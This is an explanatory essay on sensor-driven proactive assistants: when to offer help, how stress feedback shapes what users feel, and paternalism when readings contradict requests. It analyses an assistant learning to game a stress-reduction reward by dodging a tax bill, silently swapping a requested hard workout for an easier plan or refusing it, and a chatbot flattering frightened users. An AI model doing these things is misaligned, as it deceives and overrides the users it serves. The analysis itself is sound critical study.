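In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Ailin Liu and colleagues used skin conductance and mouse movements to time offers of help to 32 people. Participants came from a university and were 26 years old on average. They answered five-option general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. When the software classified someone as overloaded, a pop-up offered help. Anyone who accepted could select a word, a phrase or the whole question, and a small language model (LLaMA-2-7B) explained it.

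Two electrodes on the hand that wasn't holding the mouse measured EDA, and the software used only the slow level of the signal. The number of fast peaks had also predicted mental load in earlier data, but detecting peaks takes time, and the offer had to come while the person was still on the question. From the mouse, the software counted how often the cursor reversed direction vertically and how often it stopped for more than half a second, and added up the time it spent still. Each source had its own linear model:

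EDA score = a × change in EDA level since the question appeared + b × difficulty + constant

Mouse score = c × reversals + d × time spent still + e × number of stops + f × difficulty + constant

The letters are weights. Difficulty is easy if more than 60% of the test's reference population answered the question correctly, and hard if less than 60% did. During a first block of 20 questions, participants rated their mental load on a seven-point scale, and the software used these ratings to adjust the weights and constants for each person.

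The assistant then used the higher of the two scores, so if the electrodes lost contact, the mouse data could still trigger an offer, and vice versa. Taking the maximum reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose each model alone missed 40% of needs and raised false alarms on 20% of the questions where the user didn't need help, and their errors were independent. Together they would miss 16% of needs (0.4 × 0.4), but false alarms would rise to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). The real errors can't be fully independent, because both models use the same difficulty value.

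An offer appeared when the higher score exceeded a threshold, which started at 12 after a pilot with two people. This 12 is a point on the models' own scale and can't be converted directly into a probability. After each question, the assistant moved the threshold by one of six amounts:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | +1 | −4 |
| Offer accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Offer declined | +4 | +2 |

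Suppose a participant's score is 10 on every question. On the first question, the threshold is 12, so she gets no offer. She answers wrongly, and the threshold drops by 4, to 8. On the second question, her score is above the threshold, so she gets an offer. She accepts help and answers correctly, which lowers the threshold by 1, to 7. On the third question, she gets another offer, declines it and answers correctly, so the threshold rises by 4, to 11, and a score of 10 on the fourth question would not trigger an offer.

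Liu and colleagues based these steps on the principles that a missed chance to help should lower the threshold and an unwanted offer should raise it. The steps also imply a trade-off between the two kinds of error. While the assistant makes no offers, each right answer adds 1 to the threshold and each wrong answer subtracts 4, so the changes cancel out when 20% of answers are wrong, the same percentage as in the rule with B = 4 and C = 1. Participants got only 41% of the first block right. At that rate, the threshold would fall by almost 2 points per question until offers began, so this assistant was likely from the start to offer help often.

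### What the participants did

Each participant completed three more blocks of 20 questions, in random order and without knowing how the blocks differed. In one, the threshold followed the rules above. In another, it moved by a random amount within the same range. In the third, it followed the reverse of the rules, so a missed need raised the threshold instead of lowering it. After attempting each question, participants marked whether they had needed help.

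| | Rules as intended | Random changes | Inverted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed with participants about whether they needed help | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| Offers in 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Needs missed, averaged over participants | 21% | 43% | 44% |
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |

People also reported the least effort with the intended rules, and were more inclined to believe that the system acted in their interest.

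The paper's abstract gives a larger fall in missed needs, from 50.9% to 22.9%. Those figures probably pool all the questions, while the ones in the table give each participant equal weight. The two methods can produce very different results. If one person needs help twice and the assistant misses one of those needs, the miss rate for that person is 50%. If another needs help 18 times and the assistant misses two, the rate is 11%. The average of the two rates is 31%, but the pooled rate is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

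A rough calculation from the published averages shows that false alarms were common. The assistant made 14 offers in 20 questions, missed about 23% of needs and was right 61% of the time, which implies that participants needed help on 11 or 12 questions. By this estimate, about nine offers met a need and five didn't, so the assistant interrupted people on roughly six in ten of the questions where they needed no help.

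An assistant that offered help on every question would have agreed with participants about 57% of the time, only four percentage points less than the adaptive version, and would never have missed a need for help. With B = 4 and C = 1, it would have scored about 37 points per block, against 30 for the adaptive version. The adaptive assistant scores higher only if the penalty for an unneeded offer is nearly as large as the benefit of needed help. Most questions in this quiz called for help, but most moments in daily life would not, so constant offers there would be intolerable and good timing much more valuable.

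### What the experiment tested

All three versions used the same electrodes, mouse data and starting models, so the experiment compares ways of moving a threshold and can't show how much the sensors contributed. Question difficulty was also part of both scores. Liu and colleagues describe it as a minor factor that could not trigger help on its own, but they did not test a version that used only the difficulty and the answers, which might have performed as well without the electrodes.

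The gain in correct answers reported in the abstract, from 41% to 62%, is measured from the first block, which everyone completed before the assistant began to adapt. In the later blocks, participants had practice and could consult a language model. Even when the thresholds changed at random, the score rose to 55%, a gain of 14 of the 21 points. The remaining 7 points are a fairer estimate of what the rules added, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12.

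Even those 7 points may not come from better timing. With the inverted rules, individual miss rates averaged 44% with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. That is about the largest standard deviation possible for rates between 0 and 100%, so the assistant must have caught either almost all or almost none of nearly every person's needs. The random version's standard deviation was almost as large, at 47 points.

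The inverted rules make this likely because one mistake makes another more likely. When someone gets no offer and answers wrongly, the threshold rises by 4, which makes an offer on the next question even less likely. Some participants in this condition probably spent most of the block without help, so their lower scores are unsurprising. A better control would give each person the same number of offers as the intended rules did, but on randomly chosen questions, so that only the timing differed.

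The rules also partly determine the acceptance rate. Accepted offers lower the threshold and declined ones raise it. If people are right 62% of the time whether or not they accept, these changes cancel out at an acceptance rate of about 70%, close to the 68% that the researchers observed. The rules keep moving acceptance towards that level by adjusting the number of offers. This is useful in an assistant, but it makes the 68% a poor measure of how well the sensors detected need.

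Participants' answers about whether they had needed help are also an imperfect check, because they came after any offer. Someone who has just accepted an explanation may be more inclined to say that she needed one. Acceptance is an imperfect check as well, because people may accept help that they want but don't need. One participant accepted help even when he was completely sure of the answer, because he saw no harm in being surer.

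The largest obstacle to using these six rules outside a quiz is that they all depend on whether the answer was right. The watch has no answer key for whether its wearer should rest this evening. An ordinary assistant would mostly learn whether people accept or decline its offers, and it would have no record of the times it should have offered help but didn't. If its threshold for offering help was too high, it could stay too high indefinitely.

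Liu and colleagues argue that a miss can do more harm than a false alarm in a series of tasks, since someone who struggles with one question may have less energy for the next. They recommend leaning towards more offers in such cases. This is a reasonable argument for a large B, although comparing whole blocks can't show that one mistake led to another. Frequent offers can also create some of the need that an assistant then detects. In the interviews, some participants described waiting for help and feeling frustrated when none came.

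### Randomising each prompt

Health researchers work on just-in-time adaptive interventions, programs that use changing information about a person to decide when to give support and what kind. Such a program has decision points (the moments when it could act), a rule that chooses an action based on the latest information, and a short-term outcome that the action should improve. For a smoker trying to quit, the program might check every few hours whether she is stressed, suggest a breathing exercise if she is, and record whether she smokes in the next hour.

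A conventional trial randomly assigns people to either the whole program or a comparison condition. *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* tested Quit Sense this way. Quit Sense is a phone app that helps smokers learn which situations make them want to smoke and supports them in those situations. All 209 participants received a text message referring them to the British health service's stop-smoking website, and about half also received an invitation to install the app. After six months, saliva tests confirmed that 11.5% of the app group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 2.9% of the others.

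The apparent benefit is large, but it rests on 12 people out of 104 against three out of 105, and only 39% of the saliva samples came back in usable form. The trial was meant to prepare for a larger one. Three quarters of the app group installed the app and set a date to quit, but only about half of those, roughly 38% of everyone invited, used it for more than a week.

Even a much larger trial of this kind couldn't show whether the app's timing mattered, because the benefit might have come from setting a date, reading the advice at any hour, or feeling that someone was keeping track. Researchers have to vary the timing within the same person to test its effect.

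A micro-randomized trial randomizes every decision point instead of every participant. Each time the program could send a prompt, software in effect flips a coin to decide whether it does. A trial with 50 smokers, ten days and four decision points a day has 2,000 coin flips. Researchers then compare what happened in the hour after each decision point, with and without a prompt. Because chance alone decides which moments get a prompt, the two sets of moments should be alike in every other way, including how stressed people were.

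The same data can show whether a stress reading is useful for timing. With invented results:

| | Smoked in the next hour, with a prompt | Smoked in the next hour, without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch detects stress | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Watch detects no stress | 17% | 19% | 2 points |

Here a prompt helps four times as much when the watch detects stress, so the reading is useful for deciding when to send one. If the difference had been 5 points in both rows, the prompts would still work and the reading would still predict smoking (people smoke more when the watch detects stress), but the reading wouldn't help decide when to send a prompt. A reading can identify a bad moment without identifying a moment when help works better, and most accuracy figures for stress detectors measure only how well they identify bad moments.

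These results would also show how many prompts it takes to prevent smoking for an hour. When the watch detects stress, 100 prompts prevent smoking in eight of the following hours, or one hour for every 12 or 13 prompts. At other times, it takes 50 prompts. A smoker who is desperate to quit might accept either rate, while someone less interested might find even 12 or 13 prompts too many. Asking a user how many prompts she would accept is more concrete than asking her for values of B and C.

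*App-Based Smoking Urge Reduction Intervention for Young Adults* describes a trial protocol in which participants first report when and where they smoke for 14 days, so the app can learn each person's risky times and places. For the next 30 days, the app asks about their situation when they enter such a place, up to three times a day. Each time, it then sends one of three kinds of message at random: one based on cognitive behavioural therapy, one based on mindfulness or acceptance, or a control message that only thanks them for answering. Between 5 and 15 minutes later, it asks about their urge to smoke.

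With 80 participants, that design allows up to 7,200 randomised messages. The app chooses among versions of the therapeutic messages according to whether the person has just reported high or low stress and whether other smokers are around. It asks about stress rather than using a sensor to detect it. Because people get a message every time, the trial compares kinds of message and can't measure the effect of sending none. To test an assistant that has to choose between offering help and staying silent, a trial must randomly assign silence on some occasions.

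Body sensors fit the same design. *Smoking Cessation Using Wearable Sensors* (Hernandez, Wetter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a micro-randomized trial that gives mindfulness strategies in real time to people trying to quit, and collects data from wearables, a phone and questionnaires. The trial first aims to test whether this is feasible, which is sensible because wearables often fail to record enough data. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* draws on Sense2Stop, a trial that followed Chicago-area smokers for three days before a quit attempt, the quit day and 11 days afterwards. Only 45 of the 75 people who enrolled had enough sensor data for the analysis. Modelling stress over several days takes more data than sending one prompt, but an assistant that relies on a wearable still needs a plan for when it has no reading.

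Micro-randomized trials have limits. If a breathing exercise at noon still helps at three o'clock, people also do better at moments without a prompt, which shrinks the measured effect. A prompt may also work in the first week because it is new, then lose its effect. And these trials measure short-term effects, such as an hour without a cigarette, so researchers still need conventional trials to find out whether many small effects add up to a lasting one, such as quitting.

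An everyday assistant could use the method on a small scale. If it occasionally asked "Would a break help?" when its estimate was just below the threshold, it would learn about some of the needs it was missing. It should do this only where a wrong choice would do little harm, and the user should know that some offers are random. It would be indefensible to withhold a warning about an irregular heartbeat to learn from the result.

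### When people are willing to be interrupted

A user can need help and still be in no position to take it. If r is the probability that she would use the help now, given that she needs it, the chance that an offer does any good is p × r. Suppose the chance of need is 40%. While she is absorbed in writing a report, r might be 0.3, which gives 12%. When she gets up for coffee, it might be 0.8, which gives 32%. With the threshold at 20%, the assistant should wait for the coffee, although her need hasn't changed. (This assumes that an offer she ignores costs as much as one she doesn't need.)

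An assistant can wait to offer help when the need will last, such as rest after a week of short nights, but it should offer help quickly to someone stuck on a form that times out in three minutes.

A pause in activity is an obvious but ambiguous sign that someone can be interrupted. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* that a writer who stops typing may be concentrating, stuck for ideas or rereading. For a week, they gave 16 people a text editor that let them set up their own AI helpers and choose when each should step in. Users could choose an event, such as a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection, and a condition on the writing itself. For instance, a helper for evidence could check the text whenever the writer paused, but make a suggestion only if a claim lacked an example.

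The writers still ignored many suggestions to keep their flow. In the quiz, 30 of 32 participants did not find the assistant disruptive, and one compared it to being asked whether he needed water. The two groups used different software, so the comparison is loose, but the difference makes sense because quiz participants had come to a laboratory to answer questions and had nothing else to do, while the writers were busy with their own work. Laboratory results will probably underestimate C for someone in the middle of a working day.

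In the quiz interviews, 27 of the 32 participants linked their decision to accept or decline help to how sure they were of the answer. Some wanted help at 50% certainty, while others still wanted it when they were almost sure. Eighteen mentioned wanting to do well, and seven were simply curious. Skin conductance might reflect some of this, but it can't show how sure someone wants to be before they stop looking for help. The easiest way to find out is to ask or to watch what help they accept.

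An assistant can detect what a person is doing more easily than what the moment means to them. *When Should an AI Act?* (Jung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model, not yet tested with users, that separates what an observer can see from what the situation means to the person. In one example, someone puts on music on the bus after a stressful day. She may already be doing what she needs to recover, in which case an offer of support would interrupt her. A stress detector might still treat this as a good time to offer it, because she is sitting down and her hands are free.

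A developer can also make an offer easier to ignore. Participants in the writing study found suggestions less intrusive when they appeared as light visual cues and when the wording left the decision to the writer. This lowers C, and therefore the threshold, even if the assistant estimates the person's needs no more accurately. If a silent dot on the watch disturbs the user a quarter as much as a buzz, the threshold falls from 20% to 6%. The assistant can then be wrong more often, as long as the user still notices the dot when she needs help.

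## How being told what you feel changes what you feel

A woman's watch displays "You seem stressed. Is that right?" Until then she had felt busy, if anything. She notices that her shoulders are tight, decides the watch is right and taps "Yes". The software records its reading as correct, although the message partly caused her answer.

The message may have changed only how she describes her evening, or it may have made her tense. Her tap looks the same either way, and it doesn't show that she was stressed before the message appeared.

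When stress was rare, the imaginary 80% detector was right in about 17 of every 100 alerts. Suppose that at each alert, the watch asks her how she feels before showing any reading. She says "stressed" every time she is, and also 10% of the times she isn't. Over 100 alerts, she says "stressed" correctly 17 times and mistakenly about 8 times, so 67% of those answers are right. Now suppose the watch shows the alert first, and her trust in it leads her to say "stressed" 40% of the times she isn't. She then agrees with about 50 of the alerts, and only 34% of those answers are right.

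A developer who judges accuracy by how often she agrees with the alerts would conclude that half of them are correct, three times the real figure. If the developer then trains the next version on her answers, it will learn from 33 false alarms labeled as stress and will tend to repeat them.

### One signal, two names

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, tested whether people defer to automatic readings of their stress and emotion. In a survey of 188 people, many expected such trackers to measure their emotional experience objectively. Hollis's doctoral thesis, *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (2018), adds that respondents chose up to three kinds of personal data they would like a device to track and gave their main reason for each. Of those who chose their use of time, 79% wanted to reach a goal or improve. Those who chose stress or emotion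 more often wanted to understand themselves, and one wrote that they sometimes could not tell what their own emotions were. People who want a device to help them understand their emotions are poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

In the experiment, 64 participants received feedback based on their skin conductance (EDA). Some were told the feedback showed when they were "alert and engaged", others that it showed when they were "stressed", and a control group got no interpretation. Either description could fit, since EDA doesn't show whether a feeling is pleasant.

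The descriptions significantly influenced what people thought they had felt. Participants had ways of testing the feedback but still deferred to it. Some set aside their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions.

One reason may be that people often have no clear record of their feelings to compare with a reading. Hollis cites a study in which women recalling the past month relied on general beliefs about menstruation and mood, although their daily logs showed no relationship between the two. In another study, people under heavy mental load were more likely to rely on gender stereotypes when recalling how they had felt moments earlier. Like these beliefs and stereotypes, a stress reading gives users a ready-made account of their feelings, often while they are busy with something else.

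### Does a kinder explanation help?

In her thesis, Hollis kept the word "stress" but varied the tracker's stated purpose between groups. Students held a sensor between thumb and forefinger while they worked through 20 maths problems against the clock, and a smartwatch vibrated whenever their EDA rose. They had all read that a vibration meant rising stress. One group also read that the system would help them reduce stress, and a second read the same plus instructions for slow breathing. A third read that feeling stressed was fine and that the aim was self-knowledge. The fourth read nothing about an aim.

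Among the 139 students in the analysis, anxiety rose by an average of 5.4 points on a scale from 10 to 40, with no significant difference between groups. The groups also gave almost identical ratings of how stressed they had felt, from 15.4 to 15.7 out of 20. The self-knowledge group considered itself more successful and showed the most interest in its data. The earlier experiment changed what the signal was called, so this result is not a failed replication of it. Nobody took the exam without vibrations, so the exam alone may explain the rise in anxiety.

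The students also rated the sensor's accuracy, with group averages between 3.3 and 3.7 out of 5. These ratings have the same weakness as the woman's "Yes", because the students were comparing the sensor with their memory of an exam during which their wrist had buzzed to signal stress.

Hollis cites other research that did include a group without feedback. In one study, people who saw an automatic display of their stress reported more stress than people who didn't. Even asking about mood may affect it. People with depression who recorded their mood by text message every day reported a decline relative to a control group, and in a trial of a monitoring app for bipolar disorder, users ended with more depressive symptoms than controls. But Hollis's own 21-day trial of a mood diary found no significant difference in well-being between people who kept it and people who only answered surveys at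 the start and end. Self-tracking doesn't reliably make people feel worse, but developers can't assume that asking questions every day has no effect on the answers.

### Heartbeats that aren't yours

In the 1960s the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed that people notice their body is aroused and use the situation to work out which emotion they are feeling. Their experiment supported this for anger and happiness, but a 1979 replication found no marked effects.

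Newer devices change the apparent bodily signal instead of its explanation. In a laboratory experiment with 67 people, a watch-like device imitated a pulse with faint vibrations, and its designers found that a false slow heartbeat could regulate the wearer's anxiety.

Doppel, a commercial wristband, works on a similar principle. Royal Holloway's *wearing a heart on your sleeve* describes a test in which two groups wore it while preparing a speech. As a cover story, they were told it was measuring their blood pressure. For one group, it vibrated like a heartbeat slower than their resting pulse, and for the other it stayed off. The cover story helps rule out the possibility that any calming effect came simply from expecting to feel calmer. But because the second group's wristband was off, the test can't show whether the heartbeat matters or whether any steady tapping would work.

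*Wearables in ADHD*, a review, describes a later trial in which 49 young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder used doppel for eight weeks, with vibrations either linked to their heart rate or in a fixed pattern. Anxiety fell and focus improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them. These improvements may have come from vibration of any kind, from expecting to improve, or from the passage of time. The trial doesn't settle whether a slow heartbeat calms people in a tense moment, because its participants and length of use differed from those in the speech test.

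Feedback can also change the signal that the assistant measures. In *Haptic Biofeedback for Wakeful Rest* (2025), people rested with their eyes closed while a device vibrated in response to their live heart rate. Their heart rate fell when they wore the device on the wrist, forearm or shoulder, but their alpha waves, a brain rhythm recorded at the ear, did not change. A stress detector that relied on the pulse could have counted these people as calmer, even though the brain recording showed no sign of it. Once feedback starts, neither the user's report nor her pulse is an independent check.

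A sleep score might affect people similarly. In the study by Lutz and colleagues, mood was associated with perceived sleep, not recorded sleep. If a poor score convinces a user that she slept badly, it could lower her mood even after a good night. This is only a possibility, because low mood may also make people judge their sleep more harshly.

### When the reading comes with an argument

A language model can add reasons to a sensor reading. "You slept five hours, your pulse is up and you mentioned a difficult meeting" is harder to dismiss than a number on a watch, even if the user is only excited about the evening. One man in the study by Zhao and colleagues briefly wondered whether he cooked too much, even though the researchers had asked him to judge the software's claims about him. A user who is busy making dinner may give such claims less thought.

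Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) designed EmotionStream, a self-tracking tool that combines emotion readings from face-analysis software with users' own reports. The readings and reports can correct each other, but only if users report how they feel before they see the software's reading. Otherwise their reports may partly repeat it.

The loop can also begin with the user's words. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes press reports of people who told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation and offered no ordinary explanation. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had come to count its supportive remarks as part of the evidence for that interpretation. These accounts are of extreme cases and can't show how common the problem is. But none of the cases involved a sensor,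 so removing heart-rate data from an assistant wouldn't remove the loop.

### When feedback helps people notice

Some people miss signs of their own anxiety, and a reading may help them notice it. Nguyen, Cardy and colleagues tested this with autistic children and teenagers in *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* (2021). Their Anxiety Meter estimated anxiety from heart rate and showed it as a bar that moved from green through yellow to red, with a sound and a vibration at yellow and red. Over three visits, participants learned to use the meter and to calm themselves with deep breathing.

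On the fourth visit, participants prepared a speech and then spent two minutes reflecting on how anxious they were. All 14 who received live feedback began deep breathing, compared with 4 of the 12 who received none. Eleven of the 14 said the meter had reminded them, and eleven said they felt calmer afterwards.

The difference is large, but the trial was small and everyone knew which group they were in. Average IQ was 107 in the feedback group and 89 in the comparison group. The main outcome was whether participants said they had done the breathing. Their breathing data showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The comparison group also had a tablet, with its bar fixed in the green, calm zone. They knew they would get no feedback, but if any of them believed the green bar, part of the difference came from falsely telling them they were calm.

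It is also unclear whether the participants noticed their anxiety or only responded to the alarm as taught. This may not matter much for a child about to give a speech. Nguyen and colleagues chose participants whose heart rate had risen during an earlier stressful task and then gave them another one, so most alerts were probably right. At home, where stress is rarer, a child who breathes deeply at every alert would often be responding to a false alarm. The breathing does little harm, but the false alarms could teach the child to label ordinary excitement as anxiety.

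*affectiveviz designing collective stress related visualization* (2021) reports a similar benefit from BioFidget, which shows people how their stress data change as they practise breathing. The visual feedback made them more aware of their inner states. This doesn't mean they understood those states more accurately, because a person who believes a wrong display may also feel that she understands herself better.

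People may need to reflect on their data to benefit from it. In a 1982 study that Hollis cites, monitoring several aspects of daily life did not by itself improve people's self-knowledge, but prompting them to think about how sleep and mood were related helped them judge the relationship more accurately. This suggests that an assistant could help more by asking "What was different about Tuesday?" than by telling the user that Tuesday was stressful.

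### Keeping an independent answer

The simplest protection is to ask first, as Howell and colleagues did in their audit of face-reading software.

An assistant could also hide some of its readings at random and ask the same question each time. In the example of the 100 alerts, the user would say she was stressed about 25% of the time with the alert hidden and 50% with it shown. The 25-percentage-point difference measures the effect of showing the alert. Only her answers with the alert hidden should count as evidence of accuracy, and even those may be influenced by alerts she saw earlier in the day.

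A designer can show the signal without naming the emotion, as in "Your skin conductance rose at ten past six". Akhtar (2026), in *Reflective Computing*, calls this quality interpretive openness, one of seven that he derived from a review of 134 interactive systems. A user who reads this message can decide for herself that she was looking forward to her run. People who have trouble naming their feelings may get little from it. They need a label most, but they are also the least able to check whether it is right.

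*On Being Told How We Feel* suggests ways for users to interpret their own states more actively, and suggests that designers could use the framing effect. An assistant might tell a student whose pulse is fast before an exam that she is "alert and engaged" because that description helps. If it does, her later report that she felt alert can't show that the reading was right.

### When a calmer reading becomes the goal

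So far the reading has influenced the user. If developers reward an assistant for lowering the reading, it influences the assistant as well.

Developers already train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Anderson and colleagues argue that this works when someone can judge success at once, as with code, but fails when the pleasant answer and the useful one differ. They cite research showing that models endorsed questionable views more often than people did, and that users readily took a chatbot's personal advice but their well-being did not improve.

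Rewarding an assistant for lowering a user's pulse has the same weakness as rewarding it for a thumbs-up if the assistant collects the reward within minutes, even though a pulse is harder to fake. Suppose a user with a stress reading of 60 mentions an unpaid tax bill. Helping her open it raises the reading to 75, while suggesting some music lowers it to 40. An assistant that earns one point for each point of reduction gets −15 for the bill and +20 for the music. After enough conversations like this, it learns to change the subject whenever money comes up, even if nobody programmed it to.

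Measuring for longer can reverse the result. If dealing with the bill lowers her average evening reading to 45 for the next month, while leaving it raises the average to 70, dealing with it is better by 25 points an evening. Over 30 evenings that is 750 points, far more than the 35 the music gained on the first night. But it is hard to tell which reply caused the improvement, because during that month she may have had 300 exchanges with the assistant, a cold and a pay rise. Anderson and colleagues give this as a reason why training drifts towards feedback that is frequent and easy to collect.

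Even a month of low readings can be the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues point out that an athlete may welcome intense discomfort on the way to a personal record. The woman with the watch wants a hard training plan, which would raise her pulse during each session and could lower her heart-rate variability for hours afterwards. An assistant trained to keep her readings calm might talk her out of running, whether or not she needed rest.

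The assistant could also earn the reward without improving anything in her life. A false slow heartbeat might lower her pulse, and a suggestion to lie down would too. If the assistant learned to step in just after her pulse had peaked, it would be rewarded for a fall that would have happened anyway. Asking her whether she felt better might not reveal this, because if the assistant had just told her she was calmer, it would have influenced her answer.

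Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and could overrule its objections. The proposal is untested. Regret is self-reported, so a month of reassurance from the assistant could lower it without improving the user's decisions. Progress is easier to check when there is evidence outside the conversation, such as a paid tax bill or a finished race.

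## When the reading contradicts what the user asks for

The woman with the watch wants a hard training plan that starts tonight. Her watch recorded five hours of sleep, and the assistant infers that she needs rest. It can't act on both her request and its inference. Whether it may put its inference first is an old question in philosophy, usually asked about governments or doctors.

### What counts as paternalism

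In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is never enough reason to compel her to do something, though preventing harm to others can be. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin examines whether "never" is right, and defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only her own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. He counts laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets as paternalistic, but not laws that make lenders reveal the true rate of interest, because those give borrowers information and leave the choice to them. By that standard, an assistant that only tells the woman how long she slept isn't being paternalistic.

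Paternalism can involve deception rather than force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, when he actually died horribly. The lie is paternalistic if its only justification is her benefit and she would prefer not to be deceived. An assistant does much the same thing when it gives a user an easier plan than they asked for without telling them.

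Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes soft paternalism as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person didn't choose the act in a substantially voluntary way. Mill's example was someone about to cross a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, so a soft paternalist would hold him back by force, but would let him cross once he understood the danger. Hard paternalism also permits interfering with people who know what they are doing.

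The New World Encyclopedia lists Joel Feinberg and Mill among the notable opponents of paternalism. Even an opponent can accept briefly holding back a man who is about to cross a broken bridge, to find out whether he knows it is broken and still wants to cross.

For the woman, soft paternalism justifies little more than a reminder on the screen that she slept badly, if she has forgotten. If she remembers and still wants the hard plan, blocking it is hard paternalism, unless something has impaired her judgement.

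A nudge changes how options appear without removing any, for example by listing an easy run above the hard one. Philosophers often describe nudges as "libertarian paternalism" because the person remains free to choose. Nudges are gentler than hard paternalism, but they aren't soft paternalism, because they also steer people whose choices are informed and voluntary.

It also matters whether she is making a mistake by her own standard or by an outside one, which the assistant can't tell from her pulse. Ben-Moshe draws this distinction in *Internal and External Paternalism*. If she wants to run well in June and tonight's session would spoil her chances, she is wrong by her own standard. If she would happily give up the race for the pleasure of running hard tonight, she is wrong only by an outside standard, such as a built-in sleep target.

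### From a remark to an override

The assistant has at least seven options:

| Act | Example | Does she get the plan she asked for? | Does she know what the assistant did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the reading | Adds "You slept five hours" to the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ask | "Do you still want to start tonight?" | Yes, if she confirms | Yes |
| Recommend | Suggests an easy day but provides the hard plan too | Yes | Yes |
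| Delay | Holds the plan until morning | Not tonight | Yes, if it tells her |
| Silently alter | Sends an easier plan as if it were the hard one | No | No |
| Refuse | Won't write the plan | No | Yes |
| Contact someone else | Messages her coach | Perhaps | Only if it tells her |

The first three leave her stated wish in force. Delay is the first override, because she asked to start tonight.

The acts don't get steadily worse down the table. A refusal gives her less than an altered plan does, but she knows about it and can find a hard plan elsewhere. If the assistant alters the plan without telling her, she doesn't know to look for another. Contacting someone else, such as her coach, can be worse than either, because she can't take back what the coach has learned.

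Dworkin proposes that laws use a less restrictive method whenever one achieves the same end, even at considerable expense or inconvenience. This rule also suits assistants. Under this rule, an assistant that could have mentioned the user's five hours of sleep should not have withheld the plan.

He also thinks it reasonable to accept an enforced waiting period, like the one some couples go through before a divorce, because people in great fear or depression may make decisions they can't undo. That reasoning fits a user who wants to email her resignation at two in the morning, since she can still send it at nine. It fits tonight's run poorly, because delaying the run until morning would amount to refusing the request.

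### A request that changes on the way

The University of Pittsburgh's *Context-Aware AI* would make this decision before the user sees any answer. Software first combines data on activity, stress and sleep into a file that gives each category a severity score. A language model reads the request with this file and works out what the request should aim for, given the user's immediate physical needs. A second call to the model answers the refined request.

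Suppose the woman types "Give me a hard training plan, starting tonight", and her sleep gets a high severity score. The first call might turn this into any of these:

- Give her a hard plan starting tonight, and mention that she slept five hours.
- Give her a hard plan that begins with two easy days.
- Give her a plan for rest and recovery.

The first version adds information and respects her wish, while the last replaces her wish with something else. The middle version overrides part of what she asked for, because she specified tonight and the plan no longer starts hard tonight, though it is easy to mistake for a compromise.

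If she had asked the vaguer question "What exercise should I do today?", choosing rest would only fill in something she had left open. Similarly, the university's example is a generic fitness query that the system adjusts towards recovery, which may not override anything the user specified. But the same mechanism would handle both vague and specific requests. It overrides the user when the refined request contradicts something they specified, and a developer could have the software check for that.

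The university's description doesn't mention telling the user about the change. If she isn't told, she might complete a recovery week thinking it was a hard one and overestimate her fitness. She would also have no reason to mention that she took the watch off at three in the morning. The developer would lose information too, because users can't reject a change they don't know about, and their satisfaction would look like evidence that the rewriting works.

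An assistant that replaces a requested hard workout with an easy one is doing something different if it tells the user. If it says, "I made tonight easy because you slept five hours. Tap here for the hard session," it is recommending the easy workout as a default she can override, which is a nudge. Without the option to switch, it is refusing her request and offering a substitute. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, because she needs to know when she reads the plan that it differs from the one she asked for.

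The university presents the adjustment as protection against unsuitable or even harmful advice. Telling the user about the adjustment needn't weaken that protection much, since a user who really is too tired can still choose the easy session.

### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose the question is simply whether she needs rest tonight. She answers correctly 90% of the time and the reading is correct 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 evenings:

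| | Reading right | Reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 675 | 225 |
| She is wrong | 75 | 25 |

They disagree on 300 evenings, and she is right on 225 of those, or 75%. (It is a coincidence that this equals the accuracy of the reading.)

Let G be what she gains from an override when she is wrong, and L what she loses from one when she is right. An override is worthwhile on average only if:

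0.25 × G > 0.75 × L

G > 3L

It therefore has to gain more than three times what it risks. For any user who is right with probability u and any reading that is right with probability r, the rule is:

G / L > [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 − r) / r]

With these figures, that is 9 × 1/3 = 3.

The 75% combines two kinds of disagreement: evenings when she says she is fine but the watch detects a need for rest, and evenings when she asks for rest but the watch detects no need. These two cases look very different if she needs rest on only 50 of the 1,000 evenings and both accuracies hold whether or not she needs it. When she says she is fine and the watch detects a need, she is right on about 214 evenings and wrong on about 4. She is therefore right 98% of the time in this case, and overriding her would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct override were at least 57 times the harm of a mistaken one.

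The errors may not be independent either. If the assistant learned from her own reports, it probably makes some of the same mistakes she does, so the two will often be wrong together. Suppose they are both wrong on 80 of the 1,000 evenings instead of 25. Then only she is right on 170 evenings and only the reading is right on 20, so she is right in 89% of disagreements. If they are never wrong together, she is still right in 71%. With these accuracies, she is more likely to be right than the reading when they disagree, however much their errors overlap.

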